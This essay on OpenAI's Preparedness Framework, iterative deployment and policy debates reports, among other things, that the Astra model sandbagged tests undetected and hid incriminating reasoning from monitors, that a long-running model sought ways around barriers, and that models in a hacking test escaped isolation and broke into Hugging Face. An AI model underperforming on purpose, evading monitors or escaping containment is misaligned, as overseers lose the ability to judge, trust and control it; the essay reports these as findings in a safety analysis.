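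In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz replies that society couldn't cope with a Critical persuader even with advance warning, and that a company should track such dangers long before they become problems. OpenAI still covers the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". But that document's purpose is to explain how the company's practices fit new Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

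Some thresholds moved too, though OpenAI didn't point this out in its change log. In 2023 a model was Critical if it enabled anyone at all, trained or not, to create a known biological threat. The 2025 definition of Critical leaves this out, so such a model would probably count only as High, which would block its release but not its further development. In cybersecurity, OpenAI made Critical easier to reach. A model once had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", and now it has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (Both versions also count a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.)

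The 2025 version of the framework reduced the board's routine involvement, at least on paper. Under the 2023 rules, leadership consulted the board when appointing the Safety Advisory Group, and the board automatically received monthly reports and documents. Under the 2025 version, the board is supposed to have "visibility" and its committee can request reports, but leadership alone appoints the group.

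### If a rival releases a dangerous model

In 2025, OpenAI added a provision for cases where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help novices make a known pathogen. If OpenAI's model refused to help a terrorist, he could use the rival's instead, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI made a similar calculation about GPT-2 in 2019, when it considered how soon others would publish an equally good model.

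If a rival developer releases a high-risk AI system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

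Outsiders can easily check two of these conditions. They would know whether OpenAI had made an announcement, and could at least roughly compare its safeguards with the rival's. But if the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguards OpenAI kept would be more protective. Most of the restraint would then come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself judges.

Even without this provision, a rival's release can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other companies have already deployed. If this risk is high enough, the group might decide that weaker safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't clearly define when such a decision counts as an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

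### Where OpenAI has discretion

OpenAI doesn't say how small a risk must be before safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. It doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster or a maximum success rate for attackers. It suggests things to measure, such as how quickly staff fix a known way around the refusals, but only as illustrations. When OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, it reported that the model had refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in a test. The framework provides no way to tell whether 91.5% is enough, or how much the other layers of protection should make up for the requests the model didn't refuse.

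The Safety Advisory Group, which judges the evidence, also depends on the people who want to release the model. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The group may seek independent expert opinions but doesn't have to, and it must keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. As a check, employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results. OpenAI also promises to publish its findings and its reasons for each major release, though it may redact them.

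Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the framework has no firm rule for that case. The group is supposed to use "holistic judgment" and can order more testing. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, staff should start work on safeguards before anyone makes a formal finding.

In practice, OpenAI has often applied the stricter rules when in doubt. Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* reported in December 2025 that the company was planning on that assumption. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. When it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But no explicit rule requires this caution,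 so leadership could decide a doubtful case the other way.

### The biology threshold in 2025

OpenAI first acted on this kind of doubt in biology. In April 2025, it wrote in the new framework that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It added that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could pose them.

In June OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. It later recalled that it had also outlined its preparations, which included stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. The framework calls for starting early because safeguards take time to build and a model can't go on sale until they work.

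In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold of giving a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, including trained refusals and automated monitoring.

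Only about a month passed between the warning and the launch. The threshold affected how OpenAI released this model, but there is no public sign that it delayed the release by much. Because the safeguards were already in place, OpenAI could also release the model without establishing whether the agent had crossed the threshold, which might have required a long laboratory study with novices.

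## OpenAI's case for learning from release within limits

OpenAI holds both that releasing systems makes later ones safer and that its Preparedness Framework should sometimes block a release. It sees no conflict between the two. In an update for a February 2025 summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) even described the framework as grounded partly in iterative deployment. OpenAI has spread its reasoning over many statements, which together supply five premises:

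1. AI progresses gradually enough for developers to learn about the next system from the current one. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that models had been "growing in usefulness steadily" and called this an advantage for safety.
2. Real use exposes misuse and failures that theory and testing don't predict. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".
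3. Society needs time and direct experience to adapt. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition lets people try AI for themselves and decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".
4. A developer can correct or withdraw a system that it hosts. OpenAI wants every limited deployment to come with close monitoring and the ability to "pause, or roll back".
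5. Withholding AI has costs and concentrates power. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

If all five hold, a developer should release each system to a growing number of people and use what happens to improve the next one. But if one mistake with a system could be catastrophic, the developer has to prove that its safeguards work before releasing it.

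### How gradual progress has to be

OpenAI's case assumes that there will be useful systems to learn from on the way to AGI, not that progress will be slow. In the 2023 essay, Altman wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even a slow transition would probably be fast in its final stages. OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test": people who expected a sudden leap thought the launch made AGI more dangerous, while people who expected a series of steps saw a chance to learn.

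Small steps are not enough, though, if they come too fast. If developers need six months to understand how a model fails in use, and a better model arrives every month, they will always be studying a system they have already replaced. The Preparedness Framework gives a rough figure for when the pace becomes dangerous. A model counts as Critical in AI self-improvement if, for several months, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for example in four weeks. OpenAI warns that its current oversight might then be unable to identify and reduce new risks. Learning from release would presumably fail at about the same pace.

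Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2026), already show signs of this. In mid-August, each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because AI agents now did much of that work. But people still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The time available for learning seems to be shrinking, but these figures don't show that it has run out.

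Steady growth in ability can also produce new kinds of failure. When OpenAI's earlier models met a barrier in their working environment, they stopped and returned to the user. A model that the company trained in 2026 to work for much longer often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around the barrier. This persistence was useful but made the model harder to contain. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Critics worried about catastrophe go further and doubt that progress will stay gradual.

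### Three kinds of lessons

The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* gives a charitable version of the case. It argues that people can prepare better for the technical problem of alignment and for political problems such as unemployment if change is gradual and they have "concrete AIs to think about". The argument combines what developers learn about how models fail and how customers misuse them with what institutions learn about living with them.

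The best evidence for learning from release concerns how models fail. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of its long-running model had exposed unwanted behavior that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It said the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case strongly supports trying a model out under supervision, but because the users were OpenAI's own staff, it is little evidence of whether the public needs to be involved. Staff use can even supply realistic tests for later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor. Public release should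 still reveal more, since millions of customers will ask for things that no employee would think of.

Staff are much less useful for learning about misuse, because few of them want to commit fraud. OpenAI needs outsiders for this, and its best evidence is still the unexpected misuse of GPT-3 that it reported in 2022. The method suits harms that are common and fairly small. A company that catches a hundred spammers can see how they work and block the next hundred. It can't learn about engineered pandemics this way, because the first one would already be a disaster, and a year without one would reveal little about the next year. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the framework that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new and severe risks may require safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

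Institutions can adapt only if many people have access, so this is the argument that most directly supports releasing a product like ChatGPT to everyone. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman wrote that early versions let people "form intuitions" while society and the technology change together, and he counted the strategy among the company's best decisions. For example, a teacher who has watched a chatbot write a passable essay can work out which homework is still worth setting. She might not have read a report predicting that chatbots would one day write essays, and it would have helped her less.

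OpenAI also expects societies to build defenses as they gain experience, and calls this AI resilience. Altman and Pachocki compare these defenses with seatbelts, crash tests and driving licenses, which made cars safe enough for wide use without stopping people from driving. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives the example of cybersecurity, a field of software, standards and emergency teams that no single company or policy created. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes that governments adopt the safeguards people already agree on and strengthen them as they learn.

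These are mostly analogies, and the one about cars is only partly reassuring, since drivers went without seatbelts for decades. OpenAI has also provided some evidence against its own case. In November 2025, three years after launching ChatGPT, it wrote that the gap between how most people used AI and what AI could do was "immense", and that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. So people had formed intuitions about weaker systems than the ones that already existed. They probably still knew more than they would have if AI had stayed in laboratories, but nobody can rerun those three years to measure how much more, so this is the hardest of the three kinds of learning to test.

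### Correction and the cost of waiting

The long-running model is also evidence that OpenAI can correct a system it controls. The premise that it can correct a model is weaker once the weights are published. OpenAI accepts that, before sharing the weights of increasingly capable models, a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify them.

OpenAI's best argument against longer testing before release comes from cybersecurity, where the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets the software's owner fix it. OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI could give defenders an advantage before attackers have equally good tools. If OpenAI keeps a model to itself during that period, hospitals and power companies lose their head start. Even partial limits hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*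 (2026) reported that when OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, it acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own weaknesses. Wildavsky thought supporters of bans left out losses of this kind. But the argument favors giving defenders access first, because a general release would give attackers the same tools.

A broader argument for release concerns power. Altman wrote in April 2026 that either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or people would hold that power in a decentralized way. A company that withholds its best model can still use it for research and business while outsiders don't know what it can do. Anyone who worries about the power of AI companies therefore has a reason to be suspicious of secrecy, even if the companies justify it as caution.

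However, hosted access only partly spreads power, because OpenAI keeps control of the model. It needs that control to correct errors, so the fourth premise limits the fifth. OpenAI looks to public institutions to address part of this problem. Altman wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions about AI. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asks Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. It doesn't ask Congress to give the center the power to refuse a release.

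### Where the thresholds fit

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI releases models below the High threshold by default. It still tests them and adds ordinary safeguards, but it expects to correct many errors after release. Above the threshold, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are adequate before release. Both rules can apply to the same model. If a model gives bad tax advice, OpenAI can launch it, collect complaints and improve it. If the same model can also guide a novice through making a known pathogen, OpenAI must first show that its safeguards would stop the novice.

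This gives OpenAI a reasonable reply to the charge that its two policies contradict each other. People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors, which is close to the test that Wildavsky and Weiner proposed in 1978. OpenAI applied a similar division to public policy in 2025. It wrote that AI at about the level of that time "should diffuse everywhere", mostly with minimal additional regulation, which resembles permissionless innovation. But it also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", a requirement that resembles the precautionary principle.

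OpenAI has other choices besides general release and keeping a model secret. In March 2025 it said that if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it might limit the model to trusted users, deploy it in a constrained setting, or release things the model had made without releasing the model. OpenAI had used all three by September 2026. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It had kept the long-running model under monitoring inside the company. It had also announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, without releasing the model.

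Each restriction also reduces what OpenAI can learn. Trusted security experts may discover how a model fails, but they won't show how criminals would use it. Mathematicians who read a proof learn almost nothing about how the model behaves when someone gives it access to a company's files. So as models become more dangerous and errors matter more, OpenAI has to rely less on experience of wide use and more on tests and forecasts.

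### Noticing a threshold in time

The division works only if OpenAI notices that a model has crossed a threshold before the safeguards are due. Otherwise the default applies, and OpenAI sells a dangerous model as an ordinary product. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and a model that hid its abilities would make the problem worse. In the safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, but it said it took the trend seriously.

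Checks also now need to happen earlier. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about product launches could not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. In August OpenAI wrote that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, and that it needed to go beyond the current framework.

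The following month, OpenAI called for safety documents that would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success), well before anyone proposes a release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's argument by then covered more than product releases. OpenAI held that developers should, at each stage, start with limited access, watch what happens and widen access only if the evidence allows it.

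### What would make the argument fail

Altman has never claimed that iterative deployment is enough. In his April 2026 principles, he wrote that OpenAI also needs to make safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment. He expected periods in which the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further, and he could imagine trading some of users' freedom for more resilience. Altman and Pachocki want an international organization that could help slow frontier development when needed, but they don't say how anyone would recognize that need. With these qualifications, the argument could hold even if any single release went quite badly.

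Some of the premises could be false without ruining the argument. If institutions learn very little from chatbot use, OpenAI still has good reason to deploy models to small groups, but much less reason to launch them to everyone. The same is true if supervised trials with a few thousand people reveal nearly all the failures and misuse that a general release would. And if defenders gain no real head start from an earlier release and power stays with the companies either way, OpenAI could test for longer and lose almost nothing.

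The argument would face a much more serious problem if the next generation of models failed in ways that the current one had not revealed. Developers would then gain confidence from each successful release without gaining the knowledge to justify it. The argument would also fail if OpenAI could no longer contain or withdraw its models because someone had stolen the weights or a model had escaped its controls. It would fail too if a model crossed a threshold without anyone noticing, because OpenAI would then be using trial and error on a system whose first serious error might be impossible to correct.

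## How advocates of permissionless innovation and accelerationists judge the combination

OpenAI defends its two policies by arguing that people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Some believers in trial and error like this defense more than others. Policy writers such as Thierer object when a government requires permission before a launch, but they don't much mind a company holding back its own product. Accelerationists make many of the same complaints about regulation, but they also dislike safety rules that a company imposes on itself, because they think AI should advance as fast as possible and that restraint does more harm than good.

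### Thierer on private safeguards

Thierer came closest to telling OpenAI what to do in May 2023, when he published through the R Street Institute the testimony he thought Altman should give at a Senate hearing that was about to take place. In the speech, which Altman never gave, Thierer has Altman tell senators that the greatest risk of all is stopping AI progress. Altman would say that existing agencies, consumer laws and courts already cover much of what AI does, and ask senators to look for gaps before adding rules. He would argue that officials should judge how systems perform and leave the design to developers, because requiring perfect transparency before launch would cause endless delay. Companies would keep refining their own best practices, and two federal agencies would convene meetings when problems arose.

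Gradual release fits this program well. In his 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks we must evaluate technologies "in action, by action", through laboratory tests, prototypes and pilot programs. Thierer also argued there that precautionary rules restrain products that would never have hurt anyone and miss harms that nobody anticipated. The unexpected misuse of GPT-3 is a good example of such a missed harm, so the advocates have real evidence that developers learn things from release that they can't learn from forecasts, although some of that evidence came from small pilots.

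GPT-2 gives the advocates another argument, though neither Thierer nor the accelerationists seem to have made much of it. The wave of propaganda that OpenAI feared never came, which fits Thierer's remark to the R Street Institute that "everything new is feared until it is demanded". It also fits the history in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic. He relies on Pessimists Archive, which documents such panics. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated a copy of the essay, asked where the archive records the people who correctly predicted bad outcomes. I think the same question should be asked about GPT-2. One false alarm about propaganda is a reason to distrust other forecasts of propaganda, but only a weak reason to distrust a forecast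 about pathogens.

Thierer has apparently never reviewed the Preparedness Framework in print, so we can only infer his opinion of the thresholds. In his terms, a model that reaches the High threshold is guilty until proven innocent, a default he has spent much of his career opposing in law. He is much more relaxed about it outside the law. In the 2022 essay he wrote that a permissive policy can be "infused with the same values" as a precautionary one, as long as people pursue those values flexibly, and he favored building ethical practices into AI systems. The R Street Institute's *Our Gutenberg Moment*, which draws on his work, counts it as a success for bottom-up experiment that AI companies refine safeguards and update limits "where they're permitted to do so".

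On that view, the Preparedness Framework supports Thierer's case. OpenAI wrote a rule, decided that part of it was flawed and replaced it sixteen months later, without an act of Congress. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. He says less about the risk that a company can weaken its rules just as quickly. OpenAI has already given itself permission to lower its requirements if a rival releases something dangerous.

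Thierer would probably accept some of the thresholds even as law. The 2022 essay allows limits on civilian as well as military nuclear and chemical technologies, because people who misuse them can do grave damage, and OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers very similar risks. He would presumably leave the threshold for AI self-improvement to the company, because nobody can show that the feared disaster is highly probable or immediate, and he denies that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous.

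### The accelerationists' objection to restraint

Andreessen has called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". He went further in an October 2023 manifesto, where he called impeding AI "a form of murder". 404 Media quoted the manifesto's list of enemy ideas, which included the precautionary principle, "trust and safety" and "risk management". He wasn't writing about the Preparedness Framework, which came out two months later, but he would probably dislike it because it is risk management in the ordinary sense.

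Andreessen's complaint about what chatbots refuse to say is easier to connect with OpenAI. He warned against letting "the thought police suppress A.I.", and Fortune (2023), not Andreessen, gave ChatGPT's refusals of hateful, violent and adult requests as an example of the limits companies had set. A person could share his irritation at those refusals and still want ChatGPT to refuse to help make nerve gas.

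Andreessen's strongest argument against people who fear AI catastrophe is that their position is unscientific, because they don't offer a testable hypothesis and can't answer the question "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" That question was reasonable in June 2023, and six months later OpenAI attempted an answer in the Preparedness Framework. The framework's tests have plenty of faults, but Andreessen's argument is among his weakest against it, because a threshold that a model either reaches or doesn't is much closer to a testable hypothesis than the vague dread he was attacking.

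He also argued that AI has no goals, that people control it, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But the people in charge of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face lost control of them for a while, which can happen whether or not a model is alive.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded the movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He spoke directly about OpenAI in December 2023, the month the company issued its first framework. "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology," he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, meaning the belief that AI should slow down. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman a few weeks earlier and taken him back within days. (The board's public complaint was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, so the ideology is Verdon's diagnosis.)

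Verdon was most bothered that a couple of board members had enough power to wreck the company. He compared this with quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many fragile bits so that damage to one doesn't destroy the information. He thinks AI needs the same protection, with many organizations involved and open models not far behind the best private ones. Wildavsky had a similar worry about depending on a few big systems. Verdon didn't connect his argument to the Preparedness Framework, but it applies there too, because the chief executive makes the final decision and the board can reverse it. A corrupt or foolish leader could release a dangerous model or withhold a useful one.

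During the interview, Fridman read Verdon four proposals from a group of researchers who fear that AI is developing too quickly. Verdon did not address the one that would require companies to adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models, which is essentially a compulsory version of the Preparedness Framework. He called a fixed share of spending on safety arbitrary, said that outside auditors would appear anyway because customers would want proof of reliability, and warned against a "government backed AI cartel". In his view, whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and the market will select for trustworthy AI much as people bred dogs from wolves.

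Verdon accepts caution as long as buyers and courts demand it, which puts him closer to Thierer than the name "accelerationism" suggests. But buyers reward a model that does what they want, which is a problem when a buyer wants help poisoning people. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Both objections are strongest for the severe harms that OpenAI's thresholds cover, and much weaker for harms like a chatbot's bad tax advice.

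### Altman's 2023 call for licenses

At the hearing on May 16, 2023, Altman asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" instead of giving the speech that Thierer had written for him. The agency could also revoke licenses, according to Brookings, the Washington research institute. When critics objected, Altman clarified that only the most advanced models needed regulation. The DP Tribune quotes him as saying that "we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold", and reports that he called open-source models and small start-ups important.

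Critics quickly objected to the licensing idea. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called it "Sam Altman's regulatory moat". A National Review writer thought established technology firms were trying to keep out competition, and sympathized with Thierer for having to live through this again. Econlib, an economics site, explained the incentive: OpenAI could earn its profits through costly, constant improvement of ChatGPT, or it could get the government to reduce the number of new competitors.

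Three weeks later Andreessen developed the suspicion into a theory. During Prohibition, he wrote, sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol, and bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. In AI, he argued, the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 crisis, which was supposed to end "too big to fail" banks but left them much larger.

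Thierer's own objections were more practical. The R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* records that he thought catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance and doubted that China would follow the same rules. According to Axios (2023), he also saw Meta's openly shared model LLaMA as an early warning. Once thousands of people have copied and altered a model, nobody is in charge of it who could hold a license.

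A critic named Hedger told the DP Tribune that even if Altman's motives were "purely noble", companies big enough to cope with licensing would take advantage of it. The moat argument seems right about that effect, but it is less accurate about what large companies wanted in 2023. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed Altman, but IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", and Google also preferred to leave AI to existing agencies.

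Altman himself then abandoned the idea of a license, though it was supposed to be very valuable to OpenAI. At another Senate hearing, in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down", according to a summary in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his first. Perhaps OpenAI had come to fear delay more than start-ups, or perhaps Altman had noticed that Washington now cared mainly about beating China.

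Mowshowitz asked sarcastically whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its own systems. OpenAI did plan to vet them, and had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework three weeks earlier. So by the spring of 2025 OpenAI was testing its models privately and opposing any law that would require it to do so, which was roughly what Thierer had wanted two years before.

Altman asked for government licensing seven months before OpenAI had any written thresholds. His proposal already had the same basic structure, since developers would be free to proceed below a set line but would have to prove their systems safe above it. This order of events also counts against the advocates' warning that voluntary rules invite compulsory ones.

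### From voluntary access to government approval

Federal policy was much more in line with the warning in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing their most capable models more widely, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a clause in the order ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

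Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. At the administration's urging, it limited initial access to organizations the government had approved. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that officials had lifted the restrictions after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI had said a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release a new model.

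Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued that even a twelve-day delay was expensive, though it was far shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he points out that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost during the few months when it is among the best on sale, so each week of delay shortens that period. He added that nobody builds a hundred-billion-dollar data center to serve a hundred approved companies.

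In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained mainly that the order had created a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are", not even the administration. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so a reader might discount his sympathy for the company. But people with other loyalties agreed on the facts. Thierer called the government's vetting "not voluntary at all" in an interview in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government still hadn't published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

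A voluntary arrangement did become compulsory in practice, faster than most pessimists would have guessed, but it is much less clear that private thresholds had anything to do with it. If officials had adopted OpenAI's High and Critical levels, developers would have known roughly what they had to prove, and Ball complains that they didn't. Smith told Fortune (2026) that the government had found it had "only one regulatory tool", an export control, which was available whether or not any AI company had written a safety framework. Thierer suspected a political motive and thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". If he was right, OpenAI's rules mattered even less.

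A defender of the warning could answer that officials came to see new models as possible weapons because companies spent years publishing documents about dangerous capabilities. I find that plausible, but officials could have reached the same view from the models themselves, since a system that is very good at hacking will worry a government even if its maker has published nothing.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

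Later in 2026, the companies themselves asked for rules. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser who had been his "AI czar", told them to go ahead and slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, summed up his message as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said safety was up to the developers and the fears were "becoming a panic".

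This applies permissionless innovation to restraint, and it is the clearest statement from that side that a company should decide its own limits. Sacks also shares Thierer's preferred remedy, product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted it to discipline AI instead of an approval system, and pointed out that Europe had already made that choice, with strict rules due to start on December 9. American advocates usually cite Europe as the place where regulation killed innovation. Wildavsky, who distrusted strict liability, would have disliked the choice too.

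Sacks's advice has a gap, because although a company doesn't need permission to slow down, it can't make its rivals do the same. The companies were asking Washington for a rule that would bind all of them at once.

In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that he thought it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, though some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

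Then in November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the regulated companies would end up controlling the rules.

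The charge is partly persuasive. A large company can pay for evaluators and paperwork more easily than a small one, and a waiting period that binds every leading laboratory equally does little to put any of them behind the others. But Amodei was also asking for officials to have the power to stop Anthropic's own training, which is an odd request if the company only wants protection. Much depends on which companies a rule covers. A rule that applied to half a dozen giants would give a start-up more room, and Sacks's own concession in October supports this.

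Amodei's plan is better evidence than GPT-5.6 that limits developers set for themselves can turn into a requirement to get government permission, because a developer is asking Congress to make such limits compulsory. The plan was still a proposal in early December, and OpenAI has asked Congress for less.

### How far OpenAI's practice is permissionless

The answer depends on whose permission is at issue. The table sets two kinds of OpenAI release beside the one that the government limited.

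| Question | Model below High | Model at High | GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give permission? | OpenAI's own managers | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI and, in practice, the administration |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Those who think the model is dangerous | Those who want to release it | OpenAI, with no published standard to meet |
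| When do people correct errors? | Mostly after release | Severe dangers before release, most other faults after | Some before wide release, during government tests |

Thierer uses "permissionless" to describe the law. By his definition, OpenAI's American releases before June 2026 qualify, even ChatGPT agent, which the company launched under its strictest safeguards for biology. OpenAI also made its own decision to pause work on Astra that August. GPT-5.6 doesn't qualify, however confident OpenAI was that the model was safe. Because the term depends on whether a launch needs a permit, it is a poor guide to how careful a company is being.

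The label describes OpenAI's own decisions only in the first column, and only loosely, because staff test those models before release too. Above the High threshold, the company follows a precautionary rule. More accurately, OpenAI ran a partly precautionary policy in a country that let it choose its own policy until June 2026.

The table leaves out OpenAI's customers, who do need permission. A start-up that builds its product on a hosted model depends on OpenAI's approval and can lose it, and a security researcher must be admitted to a program to use Astra's strongest hacking functions. This is a large part of why Verdon cares so much about open models, which nobody can take away from people who have downloaded them. Thierer can reply that a customer whom OpenAI turns down can try another company, an option nobody has with a government. That reply depends on competition, and if the best models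 come from three or four companies with similar rules, a customer refused by one may have few alternatives.

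## How critics concerned with catastrophic risk judge the combination

Sacks and Thierer trust companies to set their own limits, but critics who fear a catastrophe mostly don't. Many of these critics are AI researchers or former OpenAI staff, and they think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. They disagree about what to do now. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025, with proper precautions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, called on companies to stop racing to build it. But these critics all doubt that a method that worked for chatbots will keep working once a model can outwit the people testing it.

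### Errors that nobody survives

In its March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI accepted that AI could cause an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and wrote that it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by one author who does not speak for the whole institute, argues that these two positions fit together badly. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without causing extinction. OpenAI instead treats the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn along the way.

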